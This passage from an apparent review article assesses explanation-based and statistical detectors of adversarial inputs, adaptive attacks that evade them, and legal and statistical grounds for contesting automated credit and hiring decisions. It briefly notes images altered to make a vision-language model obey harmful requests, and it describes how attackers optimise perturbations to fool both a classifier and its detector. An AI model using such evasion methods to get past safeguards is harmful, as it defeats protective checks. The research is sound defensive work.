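Results are weaker for low-resolution pictures of road signs. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026) applied NoiseCAM to a network that recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign with 90.3% accuracy. NoiseCAM computes two heat maps from the same layer. One gives each learned pattern a single weight for the whole picture, as Grad-CAM does, and the other gives it a separate weight at each position. Subtracting the second set of weights from the first should leave mainly the effect of a perturbation.

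Against FGSM attacks of four strengths, NoiseCAM had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. As the attacks grew stronger and fooled the classifier more often, the share that NoiseCAM caught fell from 45.2% to 32.3%. The heat maps of altered signs still highlighted the sign, much as the maps of normal pictures did. Part of the poor accuracy comes from the threshold, which was the median score of pictures with random noise, so about half of all noisy but harmless pictures exceed it. But the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a better one would not have made the method work.

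A simpler detector that used only the classifier's confidence, which the network already provides, had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.83 on the same attacks and caught more than 90% of them. It also raised many false alarms, but its overall accuracy of 57.1% to 67.1% was still higher than the 51.8% to 52.9% of the explanation-based NoiseCAM.

For computer security, the evidence is mixed. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* studied two networks that sort internet traffic into ten classes, including kinds of attack. Both were about 96% accurate, but their accuracy fell to 60.9% and 51.3% under FGSM attacks. The perturbations also changed the SHAP values. A detector trained on those changes did better than a fixed rule, but normal and adversarial traffic still overlapped, so the study recommends using the changes only as an additional signal.

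Bhusal and colleagues report a much better result for PASA on another traffic dataset, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. Their classifier had only two classes, and they altered the recorded features directly. They acknowledge that some of the altered records might describe traffic that nobody could send.

### Detecting attacks without an explanation

A detector can also work without using the network it protects. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics from the picture. Nine describe how its detail is distributed between coarse and fine patterns, 39 describe how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and in which directions, and two describe edges and texture. The last measures how far the picture is from a reference set of normal ones. A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then predicts whether somebody has altered the picture.

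The detector's accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when the training and test pictures came from the same attack, and between 86.17% and 99.6% when the attacks differed. It also recognised pictures altered to make a vision-language model obey harmful requests. It was right in 86.8% of these cases when pixels could change by up to 16/255, and in 98.2% when there was no limit.

These figures look better than most of those for explanation-based detectors, but they are not directly comparable because the researchers used different images, attacks and measures. They still show that many standard attacks leave traces in the image that a detector can find without explaining the network's decision. A developer who only needs to flag adversarial inputs should probably try simple image statistics and the classifier's confidence first.

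Explanations have a clearer advantage in showing where an input was altered. Tuck and Verma ranked the words in business reviews by gradient. When an attack had changed no more than six words of a review, over 80% of the changed words were among the 20 ranked highest. A person who receives an alarm can read those words and judge whether they look odd. The statistics in FeatureLens can show that a picture contains more fine detail than usual, which explains the alarm, but they describe the picture as a whole, so they do not show where it was changed.

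### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the scores so far come from attacks that only try to fool the classifier. Someone who knows that a detector is in place can try to fool both, by searching for a perturbation that minimises

(failure to fool the classifier) + c · (how suspicious the input looks to the detector)

where c sets how much weight the second aim gets. A high score against attackers who ignore the detector says little about attackers who solve this problem. In 2017, as Yang and colleagues recount, Carlini and Wagner defeated a series of published detectors by tailoring their attacks in this way. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Tuck and Verma report a test of this kind. Fidel and colleagues leave it to future work, noting that an attacker could not easily take gradients through the calculation of SHAP values. That is an obstacle for one kind of search, but it does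 not show that no suitable perturbation exists.

Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA against attackers who know how it works. They added two terms to the PGD attack, one rewarding attributions similar to those of the original picture and the other rewarding similar class scores. All 1,000 attacks still fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier. PASA's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.75 with only the attribution term, to 0.76 with only the class-score term, and to 0.69 with both. The combined attack took about 28 seconds per picture instead of 0.065, but that is unlikely to deter someone who needs to alter only one picture.

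Bhusal and colleagues consider a score of 0.69 competitive, and they think integrated gradients offers some protection because the attacked maps overlapped with the originals by only 43%. It is hard to change the label while keeping the old explanation, but an attacker does not need to keep it. To pass a detector of the usual design, the altered picture only needs an explanation that is normal for its new class. A perturbation that adds genuinely predictive patterns of that class may produce such an explanation even if the attacker did not aim for one. The attack on PASA also did not directly target δ₁ and δ₂, the distances that PASA measures, so an attack that did might reduce the score further.

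There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Florian Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial examples robustly is nearly as hard as classifying them robustly, a result that both Bhusal and colleagues and Yang and colleagues cite. The argument starts by supposing that a detector accepts a normal picture x, the classifier labels it correctly, and any altered version within a distance ε of x either raises an alarm or still gets the right label.

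Suppose an attacker changes a picture x by at most ε/2 to produce x\*. To classify x\*, we search all pictures within ε/2 of it until the detector accepts one, then use the classifier's label for that picture. The search must succeed, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any picture it finds is within ε of x and accepted by the detector, so its label is right. This procedure turns the detector into a classifier that withstands every attack of up to ε/2.

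The equivalence is only "nearly" exact because the distance is halved and the search would take far too long in practice, but it is still useful for checking ambitious claims. If a system handled 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under every attack of up to 16/255, there would also be a classifier, however slow, that was 95% accurate under every attack of up to 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Crawford and colleagues reached 61.6% against attacks of that size. A very high detection score is therefore more likely to mean that the attacks were weak than that the problem has been solved.

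### A guarantee for a few altered words

In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) give a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows the method. It applies to random subspace ensembles, a type of classifier. To classify a text of d words, such an ensemble makes many copies, each keeping k randomly chosen words and masking the rest. An ordinary classifier labels each copy, and the ensemble outputs the most common label.

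EnsembleSHAP scores a word by how often the copies that contain it vote for the winning label:

αᵢ = (1/d) · P(copy votes for the winning label | copy contains word i)

The scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote, and they rank the words in the same order as Shapley values defined for the ensemble. They need almost no extra computation because the ensemble has already collected the votes.

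Suppose an attacker may alter at most T words, and the user looks at the e words with the highest scores. For each text, Wang and Jia calculate a number r such that if any such attack changes the ensemble's label, at least r of the altered words will be among the top e.

A text of 100 words, with copies that keep 20 words each, shows why this is possible. Suppose 60% of the copies produce a "positive" vote and 40% a "negative" one, with the same split among the copies that contain any given word. An attacker who alters one word can change only the votes from the 20% of copies that contain it. To make "negative" win, more than 10% of all votes must switch, which is more than half of the votes from copies with the altered word. Over 90% of the votes from those copies will then be "negative". Any other word appears with the altered word in only 19 of every 99 of its copies, so the "negative"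 share among its copies can rise from 40% to at most about 59%. The altered word therefore gets the highest score for "negative". Altered words become more conspicuous as the number of votes an attacker has to change increases.

The guarantee weakens as T grows and is not useful against a perturbation that changes every pixel of a picture, though Wang and Jia extend the method to attacks confined to a patch. It does not cover an ordinary network that processes the whole input at once. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the ensemble samples its copies. In their experiments, which used 10,000 copies per text, it holds with 99% confidence.

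The method also does not detect attacks on its own. Every text has e highest-scoring words, whether or not anyone has altered it, so somebody must already suspect an attack and examine the list. For these ensembles, Wang and Jia rule out an attack that changes the label while keeping all the altered words off that list. This does not conflict with Tramèr's result, since ensembles of this kind are already guaranteed to keep the same label when a limited number of words are altered.

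In practice, the scores also seem to identify the words that matter. When the researchers deleted the top-scoring 10% of words from film reviews that an attack had successfully altered, the ensemble's label changed in 98% of cases. The figure was 84.5% for Shapley values, which they computed for the underlying classifier because computing them for the ensemble would have taken too long.

### How many alarms are real

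Researchers usually test detectors on about as many adversarial inputs as normal ones. In most real settings attacks would be much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 attacks, of which it catches 95. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 normal inputs, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

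95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

Someone who investigated every alarm would find about one attack for every 53 false alarms.

Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. With perfect detection and 5% false alarms, still only 2% of alarms would be real. With 95% detection and 0.1% false alarms, 49% would be real. Against the C&W attack on CIFAR-10, PASA detected 82.2% of altered pictures at a nominal 1% false alarm rate, which would make about 8% of its alarms real. Even FeatureLens, with 99.75% accuracy, would be right in fewer than three out of ten alarms if its errors were spread evenly over normal and altered pictures.

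Such a detector can still be useful if a false alarm causes little disruption, such as a second photograph or a slower check, but it is much less useful if every alarm stops a car or takes up an analyst's time. The calculation also depends on the detection rate holding up against real attackers, who can keep trying until an input gets through.

### Training a network to ignore irrelevant features

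Instead of looking for attacks, a developer can use explanations to make the network harder to attack. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, first train a network normally and then use LIME to find features it should not rely on. They treat a feature as spurious if it has a high attribution that a second, well-trained network does not support, if the output is very sensitive to it, or if its attribution varies a lot between slightly altered copies of the picture. They mask these features, retrain the network, and repeat the process. The retraining minimises

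L = L_task + α·L_adv + λ·L_reg

L_task is the error on ordinary pictures, and L_adv is the error on FGSM adversarial examples. L_reg is the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the spurious features, so it penalises sensitivity to them. The constants α and λ set the weight of each term.

They tested the method with FGSM and PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table gives the accuracy under attack and the largest change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

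| Data and attack | Baseline network | Refined network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM, 0.01 | 30.41% | 43.55% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, 0.01 | 23.06% | 41.96% |

They also attacked pictures that already had natural corruptions such as blur, snow or fog. The refined network again did better on average, but its accuracy was only 2% on foggy pictures under the strongest PGD attack.

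The improvement is large, but the L_adv term is ordinary adversarial training, which is known to help on its own. Wang and colleagues do not compare their network with one trained adversarially without LIME, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the attributions contributed. The choice of irrelevant features also depends partly on the second network, which may use patterns that people cannot see.

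Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They derive a minimum size for a successful perturbation by assuming that the network's sensitivity to spurious features is zero, but the training only makes it small. Across thousands of pixels, small sensitivities can still add up and change the decision, as they did in the attacks of Goodfellow and colleagues.

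## Can a person use an explanation to contest a decision?

Someone who is refused a loan or a job may accept the decision as correct and want to know what to change before applying again, which researchers call recourse. Or they may believe the refusal was a mistake and want it reversed, which is called contestation and requires evidence that the decision was wrong.

### What the law entitles people to

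The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Where the GDPR allows such a decision, the person affected can usually contest it, give their own view and demand that a human intervene. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A credit score counts as such a decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

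The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruled on what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, what the agency sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

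The Court held that people in her position are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. In effect, the explanation has to be faithful as well as readable. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

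The Court said the main purpose of this right is to let people give their view and contest the decision. But it also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which is better suited to recourse than to contesting a decision.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that it applies even when a human makes the final decision.

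It is unclear whether this right already applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main obligations for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 keeps the earlier date. But the right applies only if a system is high-risk, and the rules that define this are among those postponed, so an employer could argue that nobody can use the right yet. Private companies' systems already on the market before the new date may also stay outside these rules until their design changes significantly.

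Loan applicants in the EU can ask for human intervention if a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. This can include a clear explanation of the assessment. The lender must also tell applicants about this right, as Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* reports. The right comes from a revised consumer credit directive that EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023).

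In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. A reason such as "income insufficient for the amount requested" shows what counted against the applicant, but not whether the lender had the right income figure or judged it correctly.

### Three explanations of a refused loan

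Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should lead a lender to reverse a refusal by its own standards. Suppose a lender wants to approve anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold τ. Let x be the applicant's true data and p(x) the true probability of repayment for people with those data. The lender should

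approve if p(x) > τ

In practice, it has only a model's estimate, p̂, and the data on file, x̃, which may contain errors. It therefore uses the rule

approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

If the two rules give different answers, the decision is "epistemically contestable". If the applicant would have repaid, the refusal is "normatively contestable". Freiesleben and colleagues also define two weaker levels, which concern errors about anyone with similar data.

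| Level, strongest first | What is wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid | Important facts the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true data justify approval | Wrong data on file, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
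| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong for someone similar | A LIME score that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

A decision tree trained on the German Credit dataset illustrates the weaker levels. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 German marks, but would have approved a request for 1,382. With this counterfactual, the applicant can easily get a different answer by asking for 38 marks more, although that would hardly make them more likely to repay.

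The explanation is less useful for contesting the refusal. Two such similar applications should presumably get the same decision, so the tree must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 marks rather than the refusal at 1,344. The tree's overall accuracy does not show which decision is wrong either. It classified 68% of test applicants correctly, slightly fewer than the 70% it would have got right by approving everyone.

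LIME gave the amount requested a positive score for the same applicant, which means that asking for more tended to raise the estimated chance of repayment. If larger loans are harder to repay, and LIME's weighted sum fits the model closely enough, some of the estimates must be wrong, but every decision could still be right. For example, suppose the lender's threshold is 0.5 and that, as the amount rises, the estimate climbs from 0.30 to 0.35 while the true probability falls from 0.40 to 0.38. The lender is right to refuse the loan at every amount in this range because the true probability stays below the threshold.

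Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate anchors with a different applicant and a simpler tree. The anchor combined the status of the applicant's current account with a loan term of more than 31.5 months. The tree refused all 83 training applicants who met both conditions. Ten of the 83 also met a rule of thumb that people with a certain level of savings should be accepted for loans of about that length. If the rule is sound, the tree was wrong about those ten, but it may have been right about the others. An applicant who meets the rule has a stronger case, but does not need the anchor to make it, because the refusal already conflicts with the rule.

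Rules of thumb can also be wrong. A lender may reasonably refuse a 17-year-old and approve an almost identical applicant aged 18, because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult. Very high earnings may come from unstable self-employment, so a higher income does not always make repayment more likely.

### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. Models that differ only in developers' arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training, can perform equally well but disagree about individuals.

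Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 65 refuse the applicant who wanted 1,344 marks while 35 approve. If refusal is right, 35 models are wrong, and if approval is right, 65 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

This disagreement between the models is a good reason to look at the case again, but a weaker reason to approve the loan. The formula gives the risk the lender took by relying on one model, not the probability that this particular refusal was a mistake. If refusal is the right decision, all 65 models that refused are correct. Agreement would not prove much either, since models trained on the same data can share the same error.

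An applicant can contest a decision more directly by showing that it relied on wrong data. Suppose the lender's file lists an unpaid debt that the applicant has already settled. If the applicant can prove this, and the model approves the corrected application, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. People need to see the data on file to find such errors. Freiesleben and colleagues also want to let them test how the model responds to a limited number of changed inputs.

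A counterfactual can sometimes expose wrong data. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) imagine a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that it would have approved a ratio below a certain figure, and she knows that hers is already lower, she will realise that something is wrong. But the bank's counterfactual may not mention the faulty entry. Huang and Grote point out that showing her the record would be easier and more reliable.

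The remaining kind of evidence is important facts that the model never considered. The loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, or a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of an essay. Such facts can make a decision wrong even if it was right on the recorded data.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that using more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the probabilities are exactly right both with and without it. However, their proof works only if the lender's approval threshold is 50%. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 200 applicants each have an 81% chance on the recorded data. It approves them all, and on average 38 default. New evidence then splits them into 100 people with a 79% chance and 100 with an 83% chance. The lender now makes 96 wrong decisions on average, because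 it refuses the first group, of whom 79 would have repaid, and approves the second, of whom 17 default.

The new evidence still helps the lender. An 80% threshold makes sense if one default costs as much as four lost customers, and measured in lost customers, the lender's losses fall from 152 to 147. This is a reason to consider all the evidence, but the lender may then refuse more people who would have repaid. Applicants are also likely to submit mainly evidence in their own favour, and the lender usually has no model that can calculate how much weight to give it, so in practice the two sides have to negotiate.

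Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all this evidence. The right to see one's data is the clearest, and the Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people must be able to check that their data are correct. The right to give one's view plausibly covers submitting new facts. It is harder to read "meaningful information" as including access to the model or a report on how often equally good models disagree, and the Court required neither. Companies could also object that training many models is expensive and that access might reveal trade secrets.

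### Letting applicants choose the questions

Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence that shows a serious possibility of error and should trigger a review. By the lower standard, an approval for 38 marks more is probably reason enough to review the refusal.

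A counterfactual showing that an applicant would have got an interview if they had been white may be enough to demand a review for discrimination, but applicants often need more. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To contest the rejections, he would have needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, and to show that his disorder had lowered his score but did not affect his ability to do the job.

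A counterfactual may not help a person contest a decision, because the company normally chooses which of the many true ones to provide. An employer could truthfully tell an applicant that another year of experience would have secured an interview, without mentioning that being white would have too. Counterfactuals chosen for recourse are particularly unlikely to reveal discrimination, because they are supposed to suggest things people can change.

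Checking each protected attribute separately may not be enough. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Testing every combination of changes therefore takes three tests for two attributes and 31 for five, even if each attribute has only one alternative value.

Huang and Grote propose letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who understands the law, the subject and the statistics. This makes it harder for a company to hide an awkward answer. It also lets people use facts about themselves that the company doesn't have.

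In one example, a model predicts that a vegan man has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that it would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern may hold in general. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron. The explanation shows him which medical fact to raise, though it does not prove the prediction wrong. He still has to recognise the connection, and a case worker could help him do so.

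The number of questions has to be limited because people could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Case workers also cost money. Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is justified, but they warn against treating counterfactuals alone as a cheap solution.

### When explanations discourage appeals

An explanation may persuade someone to accept a decision they have good grounds to contest. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on a seven-point scale.

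Participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they learned how it reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute the increase in trust mainly to people feeling that the court respected them.

Discouraging appeals is harmful when the ruling is wrong, and the reported results do not separate wrong rulings from correct ones. A general explanation of how an AI system works contains little evidence about whether a particular ruling is correct, yet it reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for the explanation of the recommendation. Most of the effect therefore does not seem to depend on information about the person's own case, so similar explanations might discourage justified appeals as well as hopeless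 ones.

People may also react differently to a real ruling. The Nuffield Foundation's research review *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them. A more informative experiment would give some participants a correct ruling and others a mistaken one, then test whether explanations discouraged appeals against only the correct ruling.
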